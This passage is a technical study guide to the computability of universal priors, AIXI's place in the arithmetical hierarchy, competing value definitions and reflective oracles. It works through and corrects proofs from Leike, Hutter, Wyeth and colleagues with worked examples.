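The ordinary and flipped parts of the restricted prior contribute equally to the string "n + 1 ones, then a zero" and to its mirror image, "n + 1 zeros, then a one". The two values differ only through pₙ, which adds 2^(−n−2) to the first string's value if n is in Tot and nothing otherwise. If a program's guesses converged to the restricted prior, they would eventually show which case holds, and Tot would be limit computable. In the last line of their 2015 proof, Leike and Hutter subtract the two values in the wrong order, so the difference they print is never positive. Swapping the terms fixes the proof, and the corollary that follows needs the same correction.

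Normalising the restricted prior turns it into a measure, which makes it harder to classify. The proof that lower semicomputable measures are estimable also works one level up, for a machine with the halting oracle, so if the normalised prior were Σ2 or Π2, it would be limit computable.

### Notation and definitions that mislead

The books use three kinds of machine, and they differ in what they accept as a program.

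| Machine | What counts as a program for x | Length of the shortest one | Probability under coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | It prints exactly x and halts; something outside it marks its end | C(x) | None |
| Prefix | It prints exactly x and halts, and no such program is the beginning of another | K(x) | m(x), that the output is exactly x |
| Monotone | Its output begins with x; it need not halt | Km(x) | M(x), that the output begins with x |

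With plain machines, the weights 2^(−C(x)) do not form a probability distribution because their sum over all strings x is infinite. A program can copy its input, so C(x) is at most the length of x plus a constant c. For every n, the 2ⁿ strings of length n therefore together contribute at least 2^(−c) to the sum.

The difference between m and M is clearest for 0^n, the string of n zeros. The values of m over all strings sum to at most 1, so m(0^n) tends to 0 as n grows. M(0^n) stays above a fixed positive number because one program prints zeros forever. Only M is therefore suited to predicting the next bit. *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides with the same title as Hutter's book, calls the approximation M(x) ≈ 2^(−K(x)) "quite good". Hutter warns in his article that predictors based on 2^(−K(x)) can be much worse than M when bits arrive one at a time, since 2^(−K(x))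 is not a semimeasure in the sense used here and does not obey the chain rule exactly.

Some formulas for M omit a necessary condition. Leike and Hutter sum 2^(−length) over all programs whose output begins with x. Read literally, this sum is infinite, because if a 5-bit program prints x, so do its two 6-bit extensions, its four 7-bit extensions and so on, and each length contributes another 1/32. The sum should include only minimal programs, which the machine has just finished reading when it prints the last bit of x. Solomonoff's own definition also had a flaw, which Levin corrected, according to *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors*.

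The vertical bar has two meanings. In K(x | y) and m(x | y), the machine receives y as a second input, and m(x | y) is lower semicomputable. In M(y | x), the bar stands for the quotient M(xy)/M(x), which is not lower semicomputable. A reader who has just learnt from chapter 4 that universal distributions are lower semicomputable can easily make the mistake of assuming the same of M(y | x), the number that a predictor uses. Papers on agents add a double bar, as in ν(e ‖ a), for the probability of observations and rewards e when the agent takes actions a. This is called a "conditional semimeasure", but it is not a quotient of joint probabilities.

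In his article, Hutter calls a real-valued function "recursive" if a program returns its value exactly, as a fraction. This is a narrower condition than "estimable".

### The other books on algorithmic information

Chapters 2 and 3 of *Universal Artificial Intelligence* ("Simplicity & Uncertainty" and "Universal Sequence Prediction") go from Kolmogorov complexity to bounds on prediction errors and losses. They are the best source for the bounds and use the notation of the agent papers, but they are a hard first introduction to semimeasures. *New intro textbook on AIXI*, an agent foundations researcher's announcement of the 2024 book, describes the older book as well organised but "very dense".

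Chapters 2 and 3 of the 2024 book by Hutter and colleagues cover the same ground more gently, with background and Bayesian sequence prediction. The next two chapters cover context tree weighting, an efficient prediction method, and readers interested in computability can skip them. In *Marcus' AI Recommendation Page*, Hutter says the 2024 book omits much of the advanced work in the 2005 one. The 2024 book is a good first reading before section 4.5 of Li and Vitányi, but a reader still needs to work through the proofs in that section.

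The free lecture slides are useful for revision. Hutter suggests dropping the parts on minimum description length and the similarity metric from a shorter course, so readers short on time could reasonably skip the matching sections of Li and Vitányi.

Chapter 2 of Nies and chapters 3 and 4 of Downey and Hirschfeldt are only partial substitutes, because they support the study of randomness, whose main tool is prefix complexity. Both books prove its basic properties carefully and relate it to semimeasures on separate outcomes, such as m. Downey and Hirschfeldt also define semimeasures on strings, but mainly as another way of measuring complexity. Neither book develops Solomonoff's prediction theorem, normalisation or the quotient M(xy)/M(x), which the papers on agents rely on.

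Downey and Hirschfeldt's book and Nies's book do help with one step. Wood and colleagues use the Kraft–Chaitin theorem to build a universal machine with given weights. The theorem says that if a program lists requests for code words of given lengths, and the sum of 2^(−length) over the requests is at most 1, then some prefix machine satisfies every request. Both books prove it, Nies under the name "machine existence theorem". Readers who own either book can look it up there, but nobody needs to buy one just for this theorem.

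## Reading the proofs about AIXI with the books open

Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper on AIXI is a good test of the preparation so far. Its proofs are difficult mostly because environments may stop responding, and any definition of expected reward must assign such environments a value. Leike and Hutter compare two definitions, under which AIXI falls at different levels of the arithmetical hierarchy.

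The journal version of Leike and Hutter's paper renumbers the results and includes flowcharts of most of the environments in the proofs, so it is worth having both papers open.

| Result | 2015 paper | Journal | Tool | Where to learn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The older value is Π2 | Lemma 7 | Lemma 28 | Merging quantifiers | Rogers 14 or Soare (2016) 4 |
| Ties cost one level | Theorem 8 | Theorem 17 | Post's theorem | Soare (2016) 4 |
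| A tolerance of ε saves that level | Theorem 11 | Theorem 20 | Limit lemma | Soare (2016) 3 |
| No AIXI is computable | Theorem 14 | Theorem 23 | Diagonal argument, dominance | Soare (2016) 1.6; Li and Vitányi 4.5 |
| The older agent can be Σ3-hard | Theorem 15 | Theorem 30 | Many-one reduction | Soare (2016) 2 and 4 |
| The older value picks the worse action | Proposition 19 | Proposition 27 | Definitions of value | Hutter (2005) 4 and 5 |
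| The newer value is limit computable | Lemma 21 | Lemma 16 | Approximation from below | Li and Vitányi 1.7 |

### Two definitions of value

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward at step t counts with a weight γₜ, called the discount. The weights have a finite sum, and Γₜ is the sum of those from step t onwards. The examples below use γₜ = 2^(−t), so Γ₁ = 1. At the start of an agent's life, the two definitions of a policy's value are:

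iterative value = lim_{m→∞} Σ P(h) · (γ₁r₁ + … + γₘrₘ), summing over histories h of length m

recursive value = Σₖ Σ P(h) · γₖrₖ, summing over every k and every history h of length k

P(h) is the probability of h when the agent follows the policy. Later in the agent's life, P is conditional on the history so far, and you divide by Γₜ. Definition 5.30 in Hutter's 2005 book is the iterative one. The recursive one is named for an equation that expresses the value at one step in terms of the value at the next, as in the book's equation 4.12.

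The iterative and recursive definitions agree if the environment never stops. If it can stop after five steps, the history that ends there has no continuation of length six, so the iterative definition drops the rewards the agent received in those five steps, while the recursive definition keeps them.

In Proposition 19, the agent has two actions, α and β. Suppose α gives a reward of 1 and the environment then ends, while β gives a reward of 0.1 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. For α, the iterative sum is 0.5 at m = 1 and 0 at every larger m, so its limit is 0. For β, it is 0.05 at every m. The iterative agent therefore chooses β and receives a tenth of the reward it could have had. It would still choose β if 0.1 were replaced with any smaller positive number, and its loss would be greater. The recursive values are 0.5 for α and 0.05 for β, so an agent using them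 would choose α.

Leike and Hutter explain that the iterative definition is the natural way to extend game-playing search. A chess program looks m moves ahead, and the iterative definition lets m grow. It causes trouble only because semimeasures can lose probability at each step.

Readers can use this environment to quickly check any text about AIXI by working out which action the text's formula picks. The symbols alone don't show which value function is meant, because V is the iterative value and W the recursive one in the 2015 paper, and the journal article swaps them.

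### Counting quantifiers in the older value

Lemma 7 classifies the best iterative value that any policy can achieve after a given history. The proof first multiplies this value by Γₜ and by the probability of the history, which removes the quotient. Let f(m) be the best expected sum of weighted rewards up to step m, multiplied in the same way. Expectimax, the alternation of maxima and averages in AIXI's one-line definition, computes f(m). Chapter 4 of Hutter's 2005 book covers expectimax.

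1. For each m, a program can approximate f(m) from below, because f(m) consists of finitely many sums and maxima of probabilities that a program can approximate from below. Let φ(m, k) be the k-th approximation. The rewards must not be negative, since multiplying by a negative number would turn a lower bound into an upper one.
2. The value is at least q when the limit of f(m) is at least q times the factor from the first step. A program can also approximate that product from below, by numbers ψ(ℓ).
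3. So the value is at least q exactly when, for every ℓ, every fraction r below ψ(ℓ) and every m₀, there exist an m ≥ m₀ and a k with φ(m, k) > r.
4. Merging neighbouring quantifiers leaves "for all, there exists", which is Π2.

Leike and Hutter print "greater than q" instead of "at least q", the slip that the section on the hierarchy corrected.

The value is hard to approximate because it is a limit over m, and f(m) can fall as well as rise. For action α above, f(m) is 0.5 and then 0. With a fixed finite lifetime there is no limit over m, and the value is a quotient of two numbers that a program can approximate from below, so it is limit computable.

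### Ties, and a tolerance that avoids them

To choose an action, the agent has to compare values, and exact ties make this harder than estimating them. Suppose there are two actions, α and β, and the agent takes α in a tie. It takes β exactly when β's value is greater. If the value function is Δn, this is a Σn condition, because it holds exactly when some fraction lies between the two values. Taking α is therefore a Πn condition. With more actions, choosing a particular one combines conditions of both kinds. A machine with an oracle for a Σn-complete set can decide all of them, so the policy is Δn+1 by Post's theorem, which proves Theorem 8.

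For example, suppose both actions are worth exactly 0.5, and at stage k a program estimates α's value as 0.5 and β's as 0.5 + (−1)^k/k. Both estimates converge, but the action that looks better changes at every stage.

Theorem 11 removes the extra level by accepting an ε-optimal policy. With that tolerance alone, the program in the example could still switch between actions forever, so it also needs a way to stop switching. The proof in the section on the hierarchy provides one, because its machine with the halting oracle chooses once and stops.

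The tolerance can also shrink to zero over time at any computable rate without raising the level. The value of the resulting policy then converges to the optimal value, so an agent that has to be limit computable loses very little value.

The problem is easier still if the agent knows the environment and the environment is a measure, meaning it never stops. The measure is then estimable, by Lemma 4.5.1 of Li and Vitányi. The agent can also ignore the distant future. With γₜ = 2^(−t) and ε = 0.01, for example, the rewards from eight steps ahead onwards carry less than 0.005 of the remaining weight, so planning eight steps is enough. An ε-optimal policy is therefore computable if the discount is computable. The exact optimum is limit computable, again because of ties.

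### No version of AIXI is computable

Theorem 14 holds for every universal machine, and its proof uses only dominance and a diagonal argument. Suppose a program computes an optimal policy π for the universal mixture ξ over an infinite lifetime. Let μ be the environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent acts as π would, and reward 1 at every step from the first deviation onwards. Since π is computable, so is μ, and ξ gives it some weight w > 0.

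1. Let π act in μ, where it receives 0 forever. Let xₜ be the probability that ξ gives to the first t rewards all being 0. It never rises, and by dominance it never falls below w, so it converges to some c ≥ w.
2. After t zeros, ξ gives probability at least c/xₜ to the zeros continuing forever. The value of π under ξ is then at most 1 − c/xₜ.
3. A departure at this point would earn 1 at every later step in μ, which by now has a share of w/xₜ in the mixture. Departing is therefore worth at least w/xₜ.
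4. Once xₜ is within w of c, 1 − c/xₜ is less than w/xₜ. Departing is then better than π, so π is not optimal, which is a contradiction.

Leike and Hutter take the second step, that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy, from Theorem 5.36 of Hutter's 2005 book. That theorem also covers random environments, but μ is deterministic, so the falling sequence xₜ is enough to prove this step, and a reader without the book can still check the whole argument.

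The 2015 paper extends the proof to finite lifetimes in a bracketed remark, by choosing a lifetime longer than t. That step needs more argument because the optimal policy may change with the lifetime, and then μ, its weight w and the required t change too. The journal version assumes Γₜ > 0 for all t, which excludes finite lifetimes.

Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that for any computable policy, there is a "dogmatic" prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as its expected reward stays above a chosen threshold. This result is compatible with Theorem 14, though the two seem to conflict. Because μ gives no reward, the expected reward eventually falls below the threshold, and the prior no longer makes AIXI follow the policy.

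### Coding a hard set into an environment

The other lower bounds are many-one reductions to an agent's policy, in which the best action shows whether n is in a given set.

Theorem 15 does this for any Σ3 set, using the iterative value. For example, take the set A from the section on the hierarchy, the programs that halt on every input from some bound i upwards. For each i, define an environment as follows.

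1. It shows n ones and then a zero with probability 2^(−n−1), paying nothing.
2. If the agent then takes α, it receives 0 forever.
3. If the agent takes β, the environment pays 1 at every step, but before each payment it waits for program n to halt on the next input, starting from i. If the program never halts on that input, the environment has stopped.

The mixture gives environment i weight 2^(−i−1). If program n halts on every input except 0 and 3, environments 0 to 3 eventually stop giving reward and the rest give it forever. The environments that never stop have total weight 1/16, so the iterative value of β is 1/16. The value of α is 0, so the agent takes β. If program n halts only on even inputs, every environment stops after giving at most one reward. The iterative value of β is then 0, and the agent takes α, which it chooses in a tie. The action after n ones and a zero therefore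 shows whether n is in A.

Each quantifier corresponds to a part of the construction. "There exists i" comes from the mixture, because a sum of non-negative terms is positive when at least one of them is. "For every input" comes from the iterative value, which counts only environments that never stop. "There is a halting time" comes from the environment waiting for a computation to halt.

Under the recursive value, β would have positive value in the second case too, because the environments with even i give a reward once before they stop. The agent would take β for both programs. Leike and Hutter therefore get only a Π2 set with the recursive value. In that proof, β gives a reward of 1 forever, and α gives a reward of 1 forever in environment i if a search for some k succeeds. The agent takes α only if it has exactly the same value as β, which requires the search to succeed for every i.

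Neither construction forces an ε-optimal agent to solve a hard problem, because the difference between the actions can be as small as one of the weights. Theorem 17 keeps the difference above a fixed size by changing the universal machine. Let ν behave exactly like ξ until it has shown n − 1 ones and a zero. After that, α gives reward ½ forever, while β gives reward 1 forever if program n halts and 0 forever if it does not. The new mixture is ½ν + ⅛ξ, which is also universal. The weights add up to ⅝, so when the agent chooses, ν has normalized weight 0.8 and ξ has 0.2.

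| Program n | Value of α | Value of β |
|---|---|---|
| Halts | At most 0.8 × ½ + 0.2 = 0.6 | At least 0.8 |
| Never halts | At least 0.8 × ½ = 0.4 | At most 0.2 |

In either case, the better action's value is higher by at least 0.2, so any policy within 1/9 of the optimum decides the halting problem. Leike and Hutter use the weights ½ and ⅛ without rescaling them and get a difference of ⅛, which also exceeds 1/9. For the iterative value, they define β so that it gives reward only while each search in an endless series succeeds, which makes even an ε-optimal agent Π2-hard.

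### An endless lifetime at the level of the limit computable

Lemma 21 depends on using the recursive value, where looking one step further ahead only adds the weighted reward at that step. The best value up to step m therefore never falls as m grows. For action α in the two-action example, this value is 0.5 at every m, whereas the iterative sum drops to 0.

A program can approximate a limit from below by keeping the largest number found so far, provided the terms never decrease and the program can approximate each of them from below. The value after a given history is again a quotient of two numbers that can be approximated from below, so it is limit computable. By Theorem 11, some ε-optimal policy for an infinite lifetime is also limit computable, which is what the paper aimed to prove. Theorem 8 places an exactly optimal policy one level higher.

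The table collects the bounds, with "hard" meaning, as before, that every set in the class reduces to the policy.

| Agent | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the environment, which never stops | Δ2 | Δ1 |
| Knows the environment, which may stop; recursive value or finite lifetime | Δ3, can be Π2-hard | Δ2, can be Σ1-hard |
| Knows the environment, which may stop; iterative value, endless lifetime | Δ4, can be Σ3-hard | Δ3, can be Π2-hard |
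| AIXI; recursive value or finite lifetime | Δ3, can be Σ1-hard | Δ2, can be Σ1-hard |
| AIXI; iterative value, endless lifetime | Δ4, can be Π2-hard | Δ3, can be Π2-hard |

"Can be" means that Leike and Hutter prove the lower bound for an environment or a universal machine they build for the proof. They leave open whether the bounds for AIXI hold for every universal machine.

According to both papers' abstracts, AIXI is not limit computable. The table supports this for the iterative value with an endless lifetime, on a specially built machine. For the recursive value, which the journal article adopts, the lower bound is only Σ1-hardness, which limit computable functions can also have. The Π2 bound in the second row does not settle whether AIXI is limit computable in this case, because it applies to an agent that knows one particular environment, while AIXI uses a mixture over all environments.

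It is still unknown how often AIXI's best actions tie. The journal article poses this question for the iterative value, but it also matters for the recursive value. If some universal mixture produced ties after only finitely many histories, a program could store the right action for each of those histories. After every other history, the estimates would eventually show which action is better, so AIXI with that mixture would be limit computable.

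### Two further agents for practice

The journal article applies the same tools to agents that seek knowledge instead of reward, and its proofs are short enough to attempt before reading them. An entropy-seeking agent prefers actions whose results it finds hard to predict. With a finite horizon, its value is limit computable, because it is built from sums, products and logarithms of limit computable numbers. There is then an optimal policy in Δ3, and a policy within a fixed tolerance of optimal in Δ2. With an infinite horizon, both levels rise by one, since entropy can fall as the agent looks further ahead and the argument of Lemma 21 no longer applies.

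An example with two equally likely environments shows why the agent should use normalised probabilities. Action α produces a 0 in one environment and a 1 in the other, each with probability 0.1. Action β produces a 0 in both with probability 0.5. If an action produces no output, the environment stops. The agent can tell the environments apart only by taking α. Without normalisation, α scores 2 × 0.05 × log₂ 20 ≈ 0.43 and β scores 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5, so the agent picks β and learns nothing. With normalisation, α scores one bit and β scores zero.

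The other agent is a version of Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which explores whenever it expects to gain enough information and otherwise acts like AIXI. Leike and Hutter replace its optimal policies with nearly optimal ones. The resulting agent is limit computable, and for suitable discounts its average shortfall from the best possible value tends to zero in every computable environment. AIXI's average shortfall does not always tend to zero, because AIXI explores too little.

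### What to read in Hutter's two books

| Subject | Hutter (2005) | Hutter and colleagues (2024) | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in known environments | Chapter 4 | Chapter 6 | Start with the newer book |
| AIXI and the mixture over environments | Chapter 5 | Chapter 7 | Read the newer chapter, then the cited items in the older one |
| In what sense AIXI is optimal | Chapter 5 | Chapter 8 | The newer book, with Leike's thesis |
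| Games, prediction and other special cases | Chapter 6 | — | Detour |
| Agents with limited time and memory | Chapter 7 | Chapter 13 | Detour, except for AIXItl |

For a first reading about agents, policies and expectimax, the gentler book by Hutter and colleagues replaces chapter 4 of the older one. Someone checking the proofs still needs chapter 5 of the older book, because the papers cite that book's numbered items, listed earlier. Section 5.3.2 is also worth reading for its example of two environments in which the first action leads to reward 1 forever or 0 forever. The actions are swapped between the two, so whatever an agent does first, it gets 0 forever in one of them.

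The older book's claims about optimality call for caution. Claim 5.12 states the expectation that AIXI is universally optimal. Leike disputes this in section 5.6.1 of the thesis because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The remaining optimality results depend on the prior, and a bad prior can make AIXI behave badly. The thesis is also the most convenient single source for the proofs, with value functions in section 4.2, the bounds in 6.3 and the iterative value in 6.4.

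Chapter 7 of Hutter's 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* constructs AIXItl, a computable agent that Hutter's page for the book describes as superior to any other agent limited to time t and space l. Its computing time grows like 2^l, so a space limit of 100 bits multiplies it by about 10^30. The papers on AIXI's place in the arithmetical hierarchy do not use this construction.

### Recent work on what a stopped environment is worth

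The recursive value assigns no value to the time after an environment stops, as if the agent had died. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider another interpretation, in which the hypothesis has merely stopped making predictions, so the lost probability could belong to any continuation. A semimeasure then corresponds to a set of probability measures, called a credal set, with one measure for each way of sharing out the lost probability. Wyeth and Hutter take the lowest expected reward over this set, which equals a Choquet integral. If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation gives reward 0 forever, and the result equals the recursive value.

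Otherwise the definitions can disagree, as in this example from the paper. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but with probability ½ the environment stops before giving it. With γₜ = 2^(−t), an agent that always takes action 2 receives the reward at step t with probability 2^(−t), so its recursive value is Σ 2 · 4^(−t) = ⅔. The Choquet value also assumes the worst possible continuation after a stop, which is a reward of 1 at every remaining step. This adds another ⅔.

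| Value | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative | 1 | 0 |
| Recursive | 1 | ⅔ |
| Choquet | 1 | 4/3 |

Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the recursive values to 0 and ⅓, which reverses the agent's preference. The Choquet values also become 0 and ⅓, so the preference for action 2 stays the same. Leike and Hutter assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. This example shows why they warn that one can rescale other rewards without changing the optimal policy only if the environment is a measure.

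Wyeth and Hutter also replace the sum of rewards with a general utility function on whole histories. The function has to be continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of a history nearly determines its utility. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent without discounting receives a reward of 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, it should press eventually, but waiting one more step is always better.

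Wyeth and Hutter's main computability result is that the best Choquet value is lower semicomputable if the environment and the utility function both are, and the utility function is also continuous and non-negative. This generalises the step in Lemma 21 showing that the value never falls as the agent looks further ahead. They acknowledge that it does not improve the result on ε-optimal policies, which needs only limit computability. Conditioning on a history often destroys lower semicomputability anyway. The result is more useful for proving that AIXItl converges to AIXI, where it matters that a program can approach the value from below. The newer book covers that convergence in Theorem 13.2.4.

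Wyeth and Hutter's paper requires more mathematics than Leike and Hutter's. To define an integral, Wyeth and Hutter extend a semimeasure from finite strings to sets of infinite sequences, using Carathéodory's extension theorem from measure theory. Section 1.6 of Li and Vitányi is a sufficient introduction, and section 2.8.2 of Hutter, Quarel and Catt sketches the same extension. The existence of an optimal policy follows from the compactness of the space of infinite sequences, and the proof of lower semicomputability uses Kőnig's lemma (an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each node has an infinite path). The part of Soare's 2016 book on Π01 classes covers both compactness and Kőnig's lemma.

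None of the eight books covers Choquet integrals or credal sets. A reader can take on trust the one theorem that connects them, which Wyeth and Hutter cite from a 1995 article by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. Accepting it doesn't commit the reader to adopting the Choquet value. Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and point out that not knowing what happens next does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

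## Reading the papers on reflective oracles

Reflective oracles let universal agents reason about worlds that contain other universal agents. A reader of the papers about them must follow two proofs. The first uses a theorem from analysis to show that such oracles exist. The second, an argument about a Π01 class, shows that a program's guesses can converge to one of them.

### The definition, and a machine that does the opposite

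Wyeth and colleagues define an oracle O that answers questions about a machine T, a string x, a fraction p and a symbol α. The question is whether T, given x, outputs α with probability greater than p. T may toss coins and consult O itself. Let P(α) be the probability that T outputs α on x when it runs with O. These probabilities can sum to less than one, because T may run forever. O is reflective if, for every T and x, each symbol α has a cutoff q_α such that:

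- the cutoffs sum to 1;
- q_α is at least P(α);
- O answers yes if p is below q_α and no if p is above it.

If p equals q_α, the oracle may answer yes with any probability. Separate calls are independent, even for the same question.

For example, suppose T outputs 0 with probability 0.3, outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The cutoff for 1 can then be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, depending on how the oracle divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. A machine can find the cutoff by bisection, asking first about ½, then about ¼ or ¾, and so on. Bisection still works if an answer is random, because random answers can occur only when p equals the cutoff, which then remains an endpoint of the interval.

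The questions put to the oracle concern only the next symbol. The forum post *single bit reflective oracles are enough* explains why this helps. If an environment is a machine that takes the history and the first bits of the next observation and outputs the following bit, the oracle gives the conditional probabilities directly.

The machine M from the opening section queries the oracle on whether M outputs α with probability above ½, then outputs β if the answer is yes and α if the answer is no. We can now prove that the oracle's answer is forced. Let r be the probability of a yes. M always halts, so q_α = 1 − r.

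- If q_α were above ½, O would have to answer yes. Then r = 1 and q_α = 0, a contradiction.
- If q_α were below ½, O would have to answer no. Then r = 0 and q_α = 1, a contradiction.

So q_α = ½, and every reflective oracle answers yes to M with probability ½. If M queries the oracle about ⅓ instead of ½, the same argument gives r = ⅔. If M queries it about ½ twice and outputs α only when both answers are no, then (1 − r)² = ½ and r is about 0.293, an irrational number. A finite table of fractions therefore cannot store the oracle's probabilities exactly.

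### How the definition changed

Fallenstein and colleagues began in 2015 with machines that output 0 or 1 and halt with probability one. When asked whether a machine outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes if P(1) > p and no if P(1) < p. For machines that may run forever, they replaced the condition for no with P(0) > 1 − p. Leike and colleagues adopted this pair of conditions in 2016 and left the oracle's answer unrestricted when neither holds.

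Because of this freedom, if a machine never halts, the oracle may answer yes half the time for every p. Bisection then ends at a random point between 0 and 1, and Leike and colleagues use the average of that point, ½, as the completed probability. The problem is worse with three output symbols, because an oracle that treated each symbol separately could put all three cutoffs at 0.9, which add up to more than one. The 2025 definition rules out both cases by requiring a single cutoff for each symbol and a total of one.

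| | Fallenstein and colleagues | Leike and colleagues | Wyeth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output symbols | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | Any finite set |
| Machines that may never halt | In an appendix | Yes | Yes |
| Answers between the bounds | Free, but the proof yields a cutoff | Free | One cutoff per symbol |
| Existence | Proved with Kakutani's theorem | Quoted from 2015 | Proved with Kakutani's theorem |
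| A limit computable oracle | Not treated | Proved | Proved |

For two symbols, every oracle that meets the 2025 definition also meets the 2016 one, but some oracles meet only the 2016 definition. Wyeth and colleagues attribute the cutoff to the 2015 paper. The oracle constructed in that paper's proof has a cutoff, but the paper's stated conditions do not require one.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

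The proof treats a candidate oracle as a point in a large space. Each point consists of two tables. The table "query" gives the probability of a yes for every question, and "eval" gives a proposed distribution over output symbols for every machine. A "machine" here includes the contents of its tapes, so each step of a computation turns one machine into another. From any point, the following rules produce a set of new points:

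- The new query entry for T, p and α is 1 if p is below eval_α(T) and 0 if p is above it. If they are equal, it can be any number from 0 to 1.
- If T halts with output α, its new eval entry gives α probability 1.
- If T's next step turns it into N, its new eval entry is the old entry for N.
- If T tosses a coin or asks the oracle, its new eval entry is a weighted average of the old entries for the two machines that may follow. The weights come from the coin or from the old query table.

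A fixed point is a point that belongs to the set the map assigns to it. At a fixed point, induction on t shows that eval_α(T) is at least the probability that T outputs α within t steps, for every t, so it is at least P(α). The entries for each machine also sum to one, so they are the cutoffs in the definition. If T loops forever, the rules only require its entry to stay the same from step to step, so the oracle can complete it in any way.

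Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point under three conditions.

1. **The space is convex and compact.** It is a product of countably many intervals and simplices (a simplex is the set of all distributions over the symbols). In the product topology, a sequence converges when each entry converges. Tychonoff's theorem says that a product of compact spaces is compact. For countably many entries, a diagonal argument is enough: choose a subsequence on which the first entry converges, from it a subsequence on which the second also converges, and so on, then take the n-th term of the n-th subsequence.
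2. **Each set of new points is non-empty, closed and convex.** Every entry is either a fixed value or free within an interval or simplex.
3. **The relation survives limits.** Suppose a sequence of points converges, and so does a sequence of new points chosen from their sets. If eval_α(T) is above p in the limit, it is above p from some term on, so the new query entries are 1 from then on. If it equals p in the limit, the rules allow any value.

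The machine M is a one-dimensional example. If the old probability of a yes is below ½, the new one is 1. If it is above ½, the new one is 0, and at exactly ½ the new one can be anything from 0 to 1. The graph meets the diagonal only on the vertical segment at ½. Without random answers, the graph would have no such segment, and there would be no fixed point.

The books on computability do not teach the topology and convexity used in these papers. A first course in topology covers the product topology and Tychonoff's theorem, and the reader needs only the definition of convexity. Wyeth and colleagues cite Rudin to show that the space of candidate oracles has a metric, but the sum of the absolute differences between entries, weighted by ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, is already a metric on it.

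The finite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, which game theory courses often use to prove that Nash equilibria exist, is enough to prove that oracles meeting the 2016 definition exist. For each n, we keep only the first n questions and run every machine for at most n steps, stopping it if it asks any other question. The theorem gives oracle answers that meet the conditions for these shortened machines. By the diagonal argument, some subsequence of these answers converges for every question. If P(1) > p for the limiting oracle, then some finite number of steps already gives a probability above p, and the same holds for the shortened machines from some n on in the subsequence. The oracle answers for those n are yes, so the limiting answer is also yes. The condition for no works the same way.

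Fallenstein and colleagues make the link with games explicit for finite sets of questions. Given n questions about machines that ask only about each other and make at most B oracle calls each, the researchers build a game with n(2B + 1) players whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers. For M alone, the game has three players.

### Searching a grid for an oracle

The existence proof does not show how to find an oracle. Leike and colleagues give a method, and Wyeth and colleagues extend it to more than two symbols. The method lists all questions in a fixed order. A k-partial oracle assigns to each of the first k questions a multiple of 2^(−k) from 0 to 1. There are 2^k + 1 such multiples, so there are (2^k + 1)^k k-partial oracles for each output symbol.

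| k | Values on the grid | Partial oracles per symbol | Values for M that pass the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | All |
| 2 | 5 | 25 | All |
| 3 | 9 | 729 | ⅜, ½, ⅝ |
| 4 | 17 | 83,521 | 7/16, ½, 9/16 |

Both papers give the number of 1-partial oracles as two, but their definition allows 0, ½ and 1. This discrepancy does not affect the proof. At k = 10 there are already about 10^30 partial oracles per symbol, so the procedure is of theoretical interest only.

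A k-partial oracle can be tested with a finite calculation that runs each machine in the first k questions for k steps. When a machine queries the oracle on a question whose value in the table is v, it receives yes with probability v − 2^(−k) and no with probability 1 − v − 2^(−k), where negative values count as 0. With the remaining probability it stops without output, as it also does if it queries the oracle on a question beyond the first k. The partial oracle passes if the resulting probabilities break none of the reflective conditions.

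The first question is about the last column of the table, which assumes that M takes three steps. For example, when k = 3 and v = ¼, M outputs α with probability ⅝. The oracle should then say yes with certainty, but v is only ¼, so this value fails.

A (k+1)-partial oracle extends a k-partial one if no value differs by more than 2^(−k−1). The program goes from each partial oracle that passes to an extension that also passes, and backtracks when there is none. If it starts with the value 0 for M and keeps 0 at level 2, it can only reach 0 or ⅛ at level 3, and both fail. It then returns to level 2, tries ¼, and can continue with ⅜, 7/16, 15/32 and so on, towards ½.

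Rounding the answers of a true reflective oracle to the nearest multiple of 2^(−k) at every level gives an infinite path. The search therefore never runs out of options. Each level has finitely many partial oracles, so the program changes its choice at each level only finitely often, and its choices settle on an infinite path. Any such path leads to a reflective oracle:

1. The changes after level k add up to at most 2^(−k), so the values for each question converge. Let O be the oracle with these limits as its answers.
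2. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability above p when it runs with O. It does so within some finite number of steps, using finitely many questions.
3. As k grows, the table's values approach those of O and the margin 2^(−k) shrinks to nothing. From some level on, T therefore outputs 1 with probability above p when it runs with the partial oracle.
4. Those partial oracles passed the test, so they answer yes with probability 1, and so does O. The argument for no is the same.

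For the 2025 definition, the test also requires the answers to go from yes to no as p rises, with at most one value in between. At each level, the smallest fractions with a definite no, one for each symbol, must sum to at least 1, and the largest fractions with a definite yes must sum to at most 1. Both sums converge to the sum of the cutoffs, so the cutoffs sum to 1.

The margin has to be 2^(−k), as in the 2025 paper. Leike and colleagues define it as 2^(−k−1) but use 2^(−k) in the proof that a machine's output probabilities never fall along a path. With the smaller margin, they can fall. For example, if a value drops from ½ at level 1 to ¼ at level 2, the probability of a yes drops from ¼ to ⅛.

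### The search as an argument about a Π01 class

Wyeth and colleagues point out that their graph of partial oracles is not a tree, because ¼ at level 2 extends both 0 and ½ at level 1. The finite sequences of partial oracles in which each passes the test and extends the one before do form a tree. A program can check whether a sequence is a node and compute how many nodes each level has, so the infinite paths form a Π⁰₁ class. This class is non-empty because reflective oracles exist, and the limits of its paths are exactly the reflective oracles of the 2025 definition.

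Two theorems apply to every non-empty Π01 class of this kind.

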